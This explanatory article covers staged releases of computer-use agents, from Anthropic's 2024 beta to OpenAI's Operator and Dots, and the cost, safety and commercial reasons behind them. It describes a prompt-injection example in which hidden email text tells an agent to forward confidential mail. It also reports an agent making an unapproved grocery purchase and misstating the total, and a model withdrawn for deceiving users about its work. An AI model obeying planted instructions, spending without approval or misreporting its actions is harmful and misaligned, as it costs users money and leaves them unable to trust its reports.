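# Staged release of computer-use agents through previews, paid tiers, waitlists and regional holds

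## What a computer-use agent is and how access to one can be staged

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software as a person does, reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. It uses ordinary menus, buttons and forms, so a website or program needs no special connection for the AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the capability to developers as a beta in October 2024, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in January 2025 with a browser agent called Operator.

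Companies have usually released such agents to some users before others. They have labelled the agents as previews, limited them to expensive subscriptions, admitted people from waiting lists and excluded whole countries. A gate is a rule that lets some people use a capability before others, and a staged release widens access in steps through one or more gates.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user wants a week's groceries from a delivery site. The agent works through a cycle:

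1. The user types the task, and a program passes it to the model with a picture of the screen.
2. The model returns an action, for example a left click at a point so many pixels across and so many down.
3. The program performs the click on a real or virtual computer.
4. The program captures the screen again and sends the new picture to the model.
5. The model returns the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text instead or the program reaches its limit on turns.

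Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's instructions for developers, lists 17 possible actions, including typing, scrolling, dragging and zooming in on small print. The model may issue several at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. If one fails, the program reports the failure and skips the rest, because the later actions depend on the earlier ones having worked. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's developer pages describe essentially the same loop.

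The model sees the screen as a series of screenshots, so it can miss a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the post that introduced the capability, compared this view to a flipbook.

The computer that an agent controls can be supplied by the developer using the agent or by the company that runs the model. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, noted on launch day that developers had to provide the computer themselves, and the model only sent back commands. Operator worked in a browser that OpenAI hosted. In both cases the model stays on servers the company controls, and every turn of the loop passes through them. Unlike a company that has published its model for download, it can therefore check at each request whether an account may use the agent, and can switch the capability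 off later.

The loop is expensive compared with chat. Anthropic estimates that one screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the small units companies use to meter what a model reads and writes, and the tool's definitions add about 4,500 more to a request. Each request also includes the earlier conversation, so a 30-step task that kept all its screenshots would send 465 pictures in total, or roughly 465,000 to 837,000 tokens. Developers can lower the bill by caching repeated material and dropping old screenshots, but an agent ordering groceries still costs far more to serve than a chatbot writing a recipe.

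### Acting inside a logged-in account

An agent logged in to a shopper's account can spend the shopper's money, whereas a chatbot's wrong price for eggs is information the shopper can ignore. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes how an agent spent columnist Geoffrey Fowler's money. Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery and logged it in to grocery services without considering that they had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then bought a dozen for $13.19 through the delivery service Instacart. A tip and fees brought the charge to $31.43.

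Fowler had asked for a search and never approved a purchase. OpenAI had trained the model to ask for confirmation before submitting an order, and it admitted to Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards. Operator's summary also gave the wrong total, $19.68, so it was not a reliable check on what the agent had done.

Prompt injection, unlike the egg purchase, involves an attacker, who plants text in a page, email or file that an agent reads and mistakes for an instruction. On a shopping site, the text could be in a customer review. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives an example from email. A user asks the agent to draft replies to meeting requests, and one message, apparently from a vendor, contains white text on a white background. The hidden text tells the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address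 before it writes the drafts. The attacker needs no password or contact with the user. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it is enough to place content where the agent will read it.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they do not separate instructions from data. A model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream and predicts what comes next. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which intruders slip commands into a database through a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly apart. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away completely, and advises designers to limit what a system can do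 once somebody has fooled it.

A successful prompt injection can reach more when the agent is logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) advises people to leave the agent logged out when the task is only research. When it published that post in November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique to any significant extent. The collection *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 32,187 test pairs with real injections from live webpages, observed between September 2025 and September 2026. These pairs show that people are planting injections on the open web, but they don't measure how many agents have followed them.

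Companies have responded partly with safeguards that restrict what an agent may do. Operator, for example, was supposed to stop for passwords, ask before a purchase and, on email sites, work only while the user watched. Limiting who may run an agent does not by itself make it safer for the people who have access.

### Four kinds of gate

A label is a word such as "beta" or "research preview" on the product. It excludes nobody by itself, so it does not meet the definition of a gate, but it is in the list because companies announce labels alongside real restrictions and the two are easily confused. A public beta is an unfinished product that anyone eligible for the service may use, with a warning that it may fail or change. Companies use "research preview" for an early product that they offer in order to learn from its use. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, the instructions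 for computer use in the company's programming tool, describes the feature as a research preview and adds that it requires a Pro or Max plan. Only the plan requirement restricts access. A product reaches general availability when the company drops the label and supports it as a normal product, though it may still be available only to people on certain plans.

A paid-tier gate limits a feature to subscribers whose plan includes it, and companies usually start with the most expensive plan. Price does not always determine which plans include a feature, however. The same programming feature is missing from Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, which serve organisations.

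Under a waitlist, only applicants whom the company has admitted can use the agent, but others can join the list and may be admitted later. A pilot is more restrictive. It limits access to a small, fixed number of users whom the company has chosen, and other people may have no way to apply.

A regional hold excludes people in certain countries at launch, whatever they pay and however early they sign up.

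A developer can apply several of these rules to one product. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) introduced Operator as a research preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, which combined a preview label, a paid tier and a regional hold. Lifting the regional hold would have admitted a Pro subscriber in Berlin but not a free user in Boston.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

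The idea of releasing AI in stages is older than these agents. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure of being right. It accepted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to gain time for discussion.

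In May 2019 OpenAI named the method "staged release" and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with an assessment of the effects after each stage. It now gave the public a version with 345 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and gave selected partners in AI and security larger versions, up to the full 1.5 billion. Others had released bigger models by the time OpenAI published the full one, but it kept to its plan so that other developers would have a complete test case.

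GPT-2 was staged differently from most agents. The whole public received a weak model and then stronger ones, and nobody could recall a version after its release. With agents, a company typically gives one product to a small group and then to a larger group. The nearest precedent for this in 2019 is GPT-2's side arrangement with partners.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) offers a theory that fits agents better. Under structured access, a developer keeps the model on its own machines and gives users selected capabilities through a controlled interface. Shevlane distinguishes controls on use, which govern who may use a system and for what, from controls that stop users from modifying or copying it. The restrictions on computer-use agents mostly govern who may use them. They also depend on controls against copying, since a user with a private copy of the model could ignore any waitlist.

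Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted by the developer, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Computer-use agents can span several levels. Operator was hosted and Anthropic's beta came through a programming interface, and both companies could widen access in steps while keeping control of the model. Solaiman describes gating as selecting which groups of people get access, and notes that others can still get in because users share logins and screens. More openness makes it easier for outsiders to audit a system but harder for the developer to control misuse, while gating leaves the critical decisions to the company. Independent researchers without an eligible location or plan cannot test the agent at all.

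OpenAI's later policy, called iterative deployment, is to release AI systems early and in steps so that developers and society can learn from their use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* justifies this policy with the view that AI improves continuously, with no sudden jump. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The post contrasts this approach with GPT-2, which OpenAI now says it treated with outsized caution.

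Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, rejected that history. He argued that the 2019 release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The 2019 documents support him on this point, since the May update promised to evaluate the effects of every stage. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, objected to iterative deployment itself, arguing that a gradual rollout can expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought the method works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would differ so little.

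Trager's condition is hard to meet when a chatbot gains the ability to click "buy". Chaudhry's objection is strongest when access is unrestricted, and iterative deployment does not require restrictions. A company can release an unfinished agent to everybody and still claim to be learning from use. In its post, OpenAI mentions limiting a model to trusted users, but only as something it may do in future if risks grow.

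### What a gate can be for

Staged release can limit harm, a purpose that GPT-2 made familiar. With fewer users, an instruction planted by an attacker can reach fewer logged-in accounts, so the attacker has less to gain. This benefit comes from restricting the number of users, so a label such as "preview" helps only by warning them.

OpenAI said it released Operator as a preview because feedback from real tasks would help it refine the agent and its safeguards. Who gets access affects how useful that feedback is. People who pay $200 a month for ChatGPT may well shop, work and notice errors differently from people who pay nothing, so a company that hears only from those subscribers could be surprised by how free users behave.

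Restricting access can also ration computing power. The agent loop uses many tokens, so opening an agent to every free user at once would create a very large and unpredictable load. A company short of chips could plausibly limit access for this reason. OpenAI did not give this reason when it introduced Operator's model, so for that launch it remains an inference from the computing power agents need.

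Restricting access can also help sell a product. A feature available only on the most expensive plan gives people a reason to buy that plan, and partners help advertise it. On launch day, Instacart's *Ordering Groceries With an AI Agent, Like OpenAI's Operator* told Pro subscribers that they were in luck. The suspicion that companies restrict access for publicity goes back to 2019, when some critics called the withholding of GPT-2 a publicity stunt, as Nolan recounts. OpenAI had let a few news outlets try a demonstration of the model while keeping it from everyone else.

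One access restriction can serve several of these purposes at once. Shevlane observed that OpenAI admitted only approved users to GPT-3 partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared mass-produced disinformation. A high-priced tier can limit the number of people at risk, supply testers, pay for some of the computing and attract subscribers, without the company having to rank these aims.

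A restriction on access is weak evidence of why a company imposed it. When the company relaxes the restriction, and for whom, may reveal more. When Anthropic extended its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to all subscribers on its premium Max plan, it credited better resistance to prompt injection. Safety could explain why access widened then, but not why the new users had to be Max subscribers.

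## Anthropic's open beta of October 2024 and what a beta label does

Anthropic placed few restrictions on its first computer-use release. From 22 October 2024, any developer could use the capability through the company's own programming interface (API), or through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, two cloud services that sell access to models. Developers did not have to join a waiting list or buy a premium subscription. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic called the release a public beta and said it was releasing the capability early to get feedback.

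The open beta followed a smaller stage in which six companies, including the delivery service DoorDash and the design company Canva, began trying the capability on tasks that took dozens and sometimes hundreds of steps. The US and British AI safety institutes also jointly tested the new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release.

### What developers had to supply

In practice, only developers could use the beta, because Anthropic offered no finished product for consumers. Developers had to supply the program that ran the agent loop, a way for a person to type in a task, and an isolated computer for the agent to control, such as a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software).

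Anthropic published a sample version of the whole set, with a web page for entering tasks. Programmers could start from it, but most other people could not.

Developers turned on the beta with a flag, "computer-use-2024-10-22", placed in a header, a short line of text sent with each request. Anyone with access to the API could use the flag, but doing so meant deliberately asking for an unfinished feature. Anthropic added a second flag with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, for a version with dedicated scrolling and finer mouse control, and a third in November 2025. Each flag applied to particular models, so Anthropic could revise the feature for newer programs while those written for an earlier version kept running.

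The beta instructions advised developers to run the agent on a dedicated virtual machine or similar container with few privileges, keep sensitive data such as login details away from it, limit its internet access to a list of approved sites, and have a person confirm any decision with real consequences. Anthropic also asked developers to warn their own users of the risks and get their consent. These precautions are sensible, but they rule out much of what people want an agent for, such as ordering groceries from a shop that requires a login.

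Anthropic built classifiers, programs that sort activity into categories, to detect when Claude was controlling a computer and whether harm was occurring. The US presidential election was two weeks away, so Anthropic also monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites.

### Capability at launch and since

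The 2024 model was bad at using computers. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, it completed 14.9% from screenshots alone and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps. The next-best system scored 7.8%, while people generally score 70–75%. The model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another session, it stopped working on a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

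Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached 72.5% on OSWorld by February 2026, according to the unofficial Claude Code Master Guide, which puts that score within the human range. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, which it described in its *Claude Platform release notes* as a step-change improvement over the previous model. The best systems in December 2026 therefore very probably score above 72.5%.

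Scores from different years are only roughly comparable, because extra steps alone raised the 2024 score by nearly half. A model with a human-level score of 72.5% still fails more than one task in four.

### The argument for releasing early

Anthropic argued that releasing computer use then was less risky than waiting for a model that was better at it. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company assigns each model an AI Safety Level, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities. It assessed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including computer use, and kept it at Level 2, meaning its existing safeguards were enough. Models that present catastrophic risks need Level 3 or 4 safeguards.

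Computer use might make those later risks worse, so Anthropic judged it "likely better to introduce computer use now", while models needed only Level 2 safeguards. It could then start on the safety problems before the stakes were too high, instead of adding the capability for the first time to a much more dangerous model. Anthropic was trying to gain time by releasing the capability, as OpenAI had tried to do in 2019 by holding GPT-2 back.

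The argument depends on computer use being fairly harmless at Level 2. Anthropic thought it was, because the capability mainly makes it easier for a model to apply its existing skills and adds little to them. This was a reasonable view of a model that failed most of its tasks.

It also depends on lessons from a weak model carrying over to a strong one, and some clearly do. The agent loop is essentially the same as in 2024, and prompt injection still works. A developer who learned during the beta to isolate the agent's computer can still use that lesson.

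Other lessons may not carry over, because a clumsy model can look safe. Suppose two models are equally likely to follow an attacker's planted instruction, which takes ten steps to carry out. If the first model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes about 11% of the attacks it attempts. If the second gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes about 82% and does far more damage. A low number of incidents during a beta could therefore reflect poor mouse control as much as good defences.

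If the early users followed the advice, they were programmers running low-risk tasks on isolated machines, so their experience is weak evidence of what shoppers with saved credit cards would encounter.

There is some evidence that computer skills transfer easily. Anthropic trained the 2024 model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and its researchers were surprised by how quickly it learned to use others. Resistance to attack may not transfer in the same way, because an attacker can study a defence and write something that gets round it.

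Another weakness in the argument is that a company has to learn faster than its models improve. Claude's OSWorld score rose from 14.9% to 72.5% in about 16 months. The low-stakes period was also short for Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic first applied Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, seven months after the beta opened, with Claude Opus 4, which supported computer use while the feature was still in beta.

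The argument also covers when to release computer use, but not how widely. Anthropic could have introduced it at Level 2 just as well through a pilot with fifty chosen developers. To justify a public beta, the company also needed to show that a large and varied group would find problems a small one would miss. That claim is plausible, and Anthropic's request for feedback implies it, but the company did not argue for it.

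Leading models now need stricter safeguards, so the same reasoning is an argument for caution about new capabilities. A company that gives its best model a powerful new kind of action today is doing what Anthropic wanted to avoid in 2024. One policy consistent with that reasoning would be to try the action on a weaker model first.

Anthropic did not do this with its browser use tool, which reads a web page's structure as well as its image and can upload files if the developer allows it. It launched the tool in August 2026 on five models at once, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's defence, the tool extends a capability that developers had already used for 22 months, and Anthropic had expected starting early to give it that kind of experience to draw on. For a capability with no such history, the 2024 argument would favour a much slower start.

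### What changes with the label

The rules attached to a beta label can still exclude people. Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which Anthropic does not keep their requests after answering them. In March 2026 this arrangement still did not cover beta features, according to *Claude Code* (시뻘건 튼튼발자, 2026), a posted Korean version of Anthropic's instructions. A bank whose rules required zero retention could not have used the computer-use beta, even though it was open to every developer.

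That exclusion ended with the beta, as the table shows. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API, and the Files* also announced that customers who sign the company's agreement on patient data can use the tool for work covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

| | During the beta | At general availability |
|---|---|---|
| Beta header | Required | Not required |
| Actions in each reply | One | Several |
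| Zero data retention | Excluded as of March 2026 | Eligible, except with certain models |
| Work covered by HIPAA | Not eligible | Eligible under an agreement |
| The four precautions | Advised | Advised |
| Consent from end users | Requested | Requested |
| Suspected prompt injection | Model steered to ask the user to confirm | Model steered to check where the instruction came from |

The exception for certain models matters to customers who want the newest ones. Anthropic requires data from Claude Fable 5.1 to be kept for 30 days unless the company expressly authorises otherwise, so using that model may break a customer's privacy rules even if the tool itself complies with them.

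Anthropic's safety warnings hardly changed when it removed the beta label. It still tells developers that "in some circumstances, Claude will follow commands found in content", and it repeats the four precautions almost word for word. However, it changed how it handles suspected attacks. During the beta, its classifiers steered the model to ask the user for confirmation before continuing. They now steer it to check whether the instruction really came from the developer, so a person is no longer guaranteed to be asked. This suits agents that run unattended, but it relies more on the model's judgement.

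Some service terms apply whatever the label. Anthropic forbids developers to use its computer-use tool "to violate any laws" or Anthropic's usage policy. Google's tool can mark an action as needing human confirmation, and Google's terms do not allow developers to bypass that step, according to *パソコンの使用*, the Japanese edition of Google Cloud's guide.

Liability and support are harder to determine from a preview label. Software companies commonly offer preview features as is, with limited support and little promise of compensation if something breaks. Those conditions are usually in the customer's contract, not in the notice on the product. When GitHub (2026) announced a preview of computer use in October, for instance, it mentioned neither support nor compensation. A business has to read the contract to find out who pays for an agent's mistaken purchase.

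A preview can also disappear at short notice. Google added computer use to a preview of its Gemini 3 Pro model on 29 January 2026. On 26 February it announced that it would shut that model down, and 11 days later, on 9 March, it did so and redirected requests to a newer preview. Developers had computer use on the original model for less than six weeks. General availability should bring more stability, though perhaps not much more. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available in August 2026 and replaced it eight weeks later.

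### When the companies dropped the label

Anthropic's tool stayed in beta for almost 22 months, until 19 August 2026. Google's equivalent period lasted about 13 months. Google started by offering developers a preview of a specialised model on 7 October 2025, described in Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025). In June 2026 it built the capability into a general model, announced in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026), but kept the preview label on computer use.

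Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 2 September 2026, but for a while its documentation still listed computer use on that model as a preview, according to TechDevNotes (2026), a site that tracks changes to the documentation. A week after the release, Google made isolated computers for computer-use agents generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

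Gemini's computer use became generally available on 30 October, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini Computer Use Is Generally Available* (2026). By November, Google Cloud was listing it among the ordinary capabilities of new Gemini 4 models, alongside running code and searching the web.

When they announced general availability, neither company gave an error rate or an attack success rate that its tool had to meet first. High test scores do not seem to have been enough, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the human range on OSWorld six months before Anthropic ended the beta. Anthropic's announcement was mostly about speed, reliability and fitness for regulated work. Anthropic quoted a customer whose longest insurance workflow had fallen from 32 minutes to 13, with costs down by about 30% and every task completed. The testimonial indicates what Anthropic thought buyers were waiting for, although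 companies choose testimonials because they are favourable.

Safety may still have played a part. Google added prompt-injection detection in June 2026, four months before it dropped the label, and Anthropic had introduced its own during the beta. Either company could have privately required such a defence before general availability. Developers have to switch on Google's detection themselves, so if Google had such a requirement, an optional defence was enough to meet it.

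GitHub's preview shows that the label is a poor guide to risk. GitHub added computer use to its programming assistant Copilot on 1 October 2026, six weeks after Anthropic ended its beta. Copilot works on the user's own Mac or Windows computer, alongside their files and logged-in applications. Anthropic advises developers to run an agent on a separate machine with few privileges, so GitHub's setup is more exposed.

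GitHub leaves the feature off until the user turns it on, and organisations can disable it for their staff. Copilot also needs the user's approval before it controls an application. The user can choose to always allow an application, and that permission seems to cover the whole program, so somebody who always allows a browser may have given Copilot access to every account open in it. These controls protect users whether or not GitHub calls the product a preview.

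Anthropic's own tool still has different labels on different platforms. In its October 2026 instructions, the company listed computer use as generally available on its API and on Google Cloud, but as a beta on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry service. However, AWS's *Use computer use tools to automate GUI tasks with Amazon Bedrock models* describes the new version as generally available on newer Claude models, and only the older versions as beta. Amazon may have moved the new version out of beta after Anthropic wrote its list. A Claude model is equally easy to fool on any company's servers, so the labels reflect how far along each seller's product is.

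## Releasing to the highest-priced plan first, from Operator to Dots

On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month and was its most expensive consumer plan at the time. They used it at a separate website, operator.chatgpt.com. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that it was "starting small" to keep the rollout safe and gradual, and that it hoped to learn quickly from a limited audience.

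In the same post, OpenAI said developers would get the model behind Operator "soon". Operator itself would come later to subscribers to Plus, which cost $20 a month, and to Team and Enterprise, the plans for organisations, and OpenAI would build it into ChatGPT. This wider release would go ahead once OpenAI was "confident in its safety and usability at scale".

### From a separate website to ChatGPT agent

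Developers got access next, in March 2025, when OpenAI released the model as a research preview in its API. It was open only to selected customers in the upper three of five usage tiers. Developers move up these tiers mainly by spending money with OpenAI, and tier 3 then required $100 in past payments, which could have gone toward any of the company's models. That was half the price of one month of Pro. The threshold was more plausibly meant to keep out new and throwaway accounts than to cover costs, since developers also pay for every token they use and OpenAI hardly needed it for that.

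In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model that ran Operator with a version of o3, a newer model that works through a problem at length before it acts. Developers stayed on the original, which combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with extra training in reasoning. From then on the two groups of early users were trying different models, so a fault one group reported might not exist in the other's version.

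OpenAI moved Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and said it would close the old site within weeks. Operator had worked in a browser, whereas the new agent had its own computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, or to analyse three competitors and make a slide deck. In January OpenAI had listed slideshows among the tasks Operator had trouble with.

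MacRumors (2025) reported that Pro users would have the agent by the end of the day, Plus and Team users over the next few days, and Enterprise and Education users in the coming weeks. Pro users could send it 400 messages a month and other paying users 40, with credits for those who wanted more.

Pro cost ten times as much as Plus and included ten times as many messages, so subscribers to either plan got two messages per dollar. The price of a plan had determined who could use the agent in January, but from July it determined how much each person could use it.

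### The January condition and the July release

OpenAI had never said how it would measure its confidence. The January post gives no error rate, attack success rate or number of users that would count as enough. The note that the company added to the top of that post in July does not mention the condition. It says that Operator is "now fully integrated into ChatGPT" and tells people where to find it.

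In the launch post for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened Operator's controls and added new safeguards, but conceded that the agent's extra tools and wider reach still made the overall risk higher. A product can be riskier than the last one and still be safe enough to sell, but readers of the January promise would probably have expected access to widen because the risk had fallen.

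The "at scale" condition was also hard to meet within the Pro plan, because no larger and less experienced group had used the agent. OpenAI could have tried the agent on a sample of Plus accounts for some weeks and compared the results. With ChatGPT agent, it left a few days between the plans, which is long enough to catch a crash or an overloaded server but too short to learn much about rare failures.

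Another difficulty is that OpenAI changed the product on the same day it widened the audience. Pro subscribers had spent almost six months with an agent confined to a browser, and for most of that time it ran on a model OpenAI had since replaced. Plus subscribers then received an agent with a computer. Much of what OpenAI had learned presumably still applied, since both agents read web pages and could buy things. But the new abilities had only days of limited release before they reached more users.

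OpenAI also kept the interval between plans short with a later agent. On 9 July 2026 it released ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer jobs across a user's apps and files and produces finished documents and spreadsheets. The Pro, Pro Lite, Enterprise and Edu plans got it first, and Plus and Business users were to follow "in the next few days", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). The first group this time included Enterprise customers, who had waited behind Plus users in 2025.

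### Dots, plan by plan

The release of dots brought back a longer wait for users on lower-priced plans. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September 2026, describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets out what it may do without asking. The dot then works on its own cloud computer and continues between conversations. Dots are meant for people who don't want to watch them work, whereas Operator was supposed to work on email sites only while the user watched.

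According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI launched Dots gradually to adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans. It excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Enterprise customers could use Dots as a beta, which was off until their organisation turned it on. The launch did not include Business Standard, the lower-tier Business plan.

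By then OpenAI sold Pro plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, having introduced the $500 plan on the same day as Dots. The $500 plan came with the largest allowance and a faster version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that ran Dots. But every Pro and Business Premium subscriber got one dot, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, so an individual could get one for $100 a month, half what access to Operator had cost.

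On 28 October, OpenAI began a beta that let Pro users in the United States text their dot from a phone. The feature was available to fewer people than dots themselves, since Pro subscribers in Canada could have a dot but not text it.

OpenAI tested Dots on cheaper plans in November. Dent's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents on its $20 per month Plus* (2026) reported the test on the 20th, and Europa Press' *OpenAI prueba a extender Dots para usuarios suscritos al plan ChatGPT Plus* (2026) added that OpenAI had chosen which Plus users took part and was also extending Dots to Business Standard. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that both plans had access worldwide. At the same time, the company opened Dots to the excluded European countries and turned Dots on by default for Enterprise.

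| Date | Agent | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Operator | Pro ($200) in the United States |
| March 2025 | Operator's model | Selected developers in usage tiers 3 to 5 |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Pro the same day, Plus and Team within days, Enterprise and Education within weeks |
| 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Work | Pro, Pro Lite, Enterprise and Edu, with Plus and Business due within days |
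| 29 September 2026 | Dots | Pro (from $100) outside the excluded European countries, Business Premium, and Enterprise as a beta that was off by default |
| November 2026 | Dots | A selected group of Plus users, and Business Standard, as a test |
| 2 December 2026 | Dots | Plus and Business Standard worldwide, the excluded European countries, and Enterprise by default |

Free users and subscribers to Go, a cheap plan below Plus, still do not have Dots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at the launch to expect a mass-market product for billions of people "someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

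### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI said it released Operator to a small group first for safety and to learn, and some of what it hoped to learn was commercial or civic. For instance, it was working with the city of Stockton, California, on using Operator to help residents enrol in city services.

Learning was also part of OpenAI's explanation for Dots. The company told reporters in December that Pro subscribers are "really eager early adopters" and that it had worked with them to make Dots more reliable and capable. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it now had a product able to scale to the needs of Plus users. This resembles the January 2025 condition, which also included usability at scale, but it no longer mentions safety.

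The new reason for starting with the highest-priced plan was computing cost. Samir Ahmed, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the same briefing that the company could bring Dots to cheaper plans as its models became more capable and needed fewer tokens.

*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which OpenAI published on launch day, describes a protected workspace for each dot, rules that the user can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. A dot has to ask before it changes a password, permanently deletes data or installs software. The day before the launch, OpenAI had announced that it was scrapping a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Altman and other executives stressed that Dots would run on GPT-6 Astra instead. Safety therefore affected which model OpenAI used and what a dot could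 do alone, but there is less evidence that it determined which plan came first.

OpenAI often gives new features to expensive plans first, Forlini notes, as it did with Codex, its programming agent, in May 2025. According to its release notes, it did the same on 9 October 2026 with a feature that raises almost no safety concerns. The feature suggests the user's next message to Codex, which the user must accept and send. OpenAI began testing it in every region it serves, but only with Pro subscribers. Since Pro subscribers get even text suggestions first, their early access to an agent is little evidence of how dangerous OpenAI considered the agent.

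### Why an agent costs more to serve than a chatbot

A chatbot usually answers a question with one call to the model, whereas an agent calls the model at every step and resends the earlier conversation each time. The cost therefore grows faster than the length of the task. If an agent takes one screenshot per step and keeps them all, a task of *n* steps sends *n*(*n* + 1)/2 screenshots in total. Doubling a task from 30 steps to 60 nearly quadruples the total, from 465 to 1,830.

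Suppose a company spends $1 to process a million tokens. A 1,000-token recipe then costs it a tenth of a cent, while the screenshots in the 30-step task, at 465,000 to 837,000 tokens, cost it 47 to 84 cents. One such task a day costs $14 to $25 a month, about the price of a Plus subscription. Ten a day cost $140 to $251 a month, more than the cheapest Pro plan brings in. Caching and dropping old screenshots can lower these figures a great deal, but the company still pays for every step while the user pays a fixed price.

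Dots add a further cost because OpenAI has to provide a computer for each one as well as the model that controls it. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, says each Dot has its own cloud computer and describes Dots as "on the compute heavy side" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*).

Dots can also use more computing per person than a chatbot, because a chatbot user has to type, read and sleep, while a dot can watch apartment listings all night. Fry expects Dots to run constantly in the background, and the more they do, the less a user's own time will limit the computing bill.

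### How far cost set the pace for Dots

The best evidence that cost mattered is what OpenAI's Fry told reporters at a dinner on 2 November, a month before Plus subscribers got access to Dots. He said that bringing Dots to the masses would require a breakthrough in computing efficiency, which he expected to happen. His explanation is more credible because he gave it while the admission was still mildly embarrassing, rather than after the delay, when a company can choose whichever reason sounds best.

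OpenAI's next steps fit his account. On 3 November it announced a system that sends different tasks to different models. GPT-6 Astra had originally handled everything, but GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model that needs less computing power, could now take some of the work. In mid-November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which use fewer tokens on demanding tasks. The test on Plus accounts became public within days, and the full opening followed.

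GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. OpenAI measures this with LifeVal, a set of tests it introduced in November that includes booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. This figure is more relevant here than price per token because the tests are close to what people ask a dot to do, and because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it takes twice as many steps.

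The price of the cheapest plan with Dots fell from $100 to $20, a fifth of what it was, while the cost of a hard task could fall to a seventh. If a Plus subscriber ran as many of these tasks as a Pro subscriber had, and GPT-6.2 Sol did all the work that GPT-6 Astra used to do, OpenAI would collect 40% more revenue for each dollar it spent on the model. The real improvement must be smaller, because some tasks still need the larger model and the cloud computer does not become cheaper when the model does. Still, the saving is large enough to make a $20 plan with Dots plausible, whereas a few months earlier such a plan would probably have lost money on active users.

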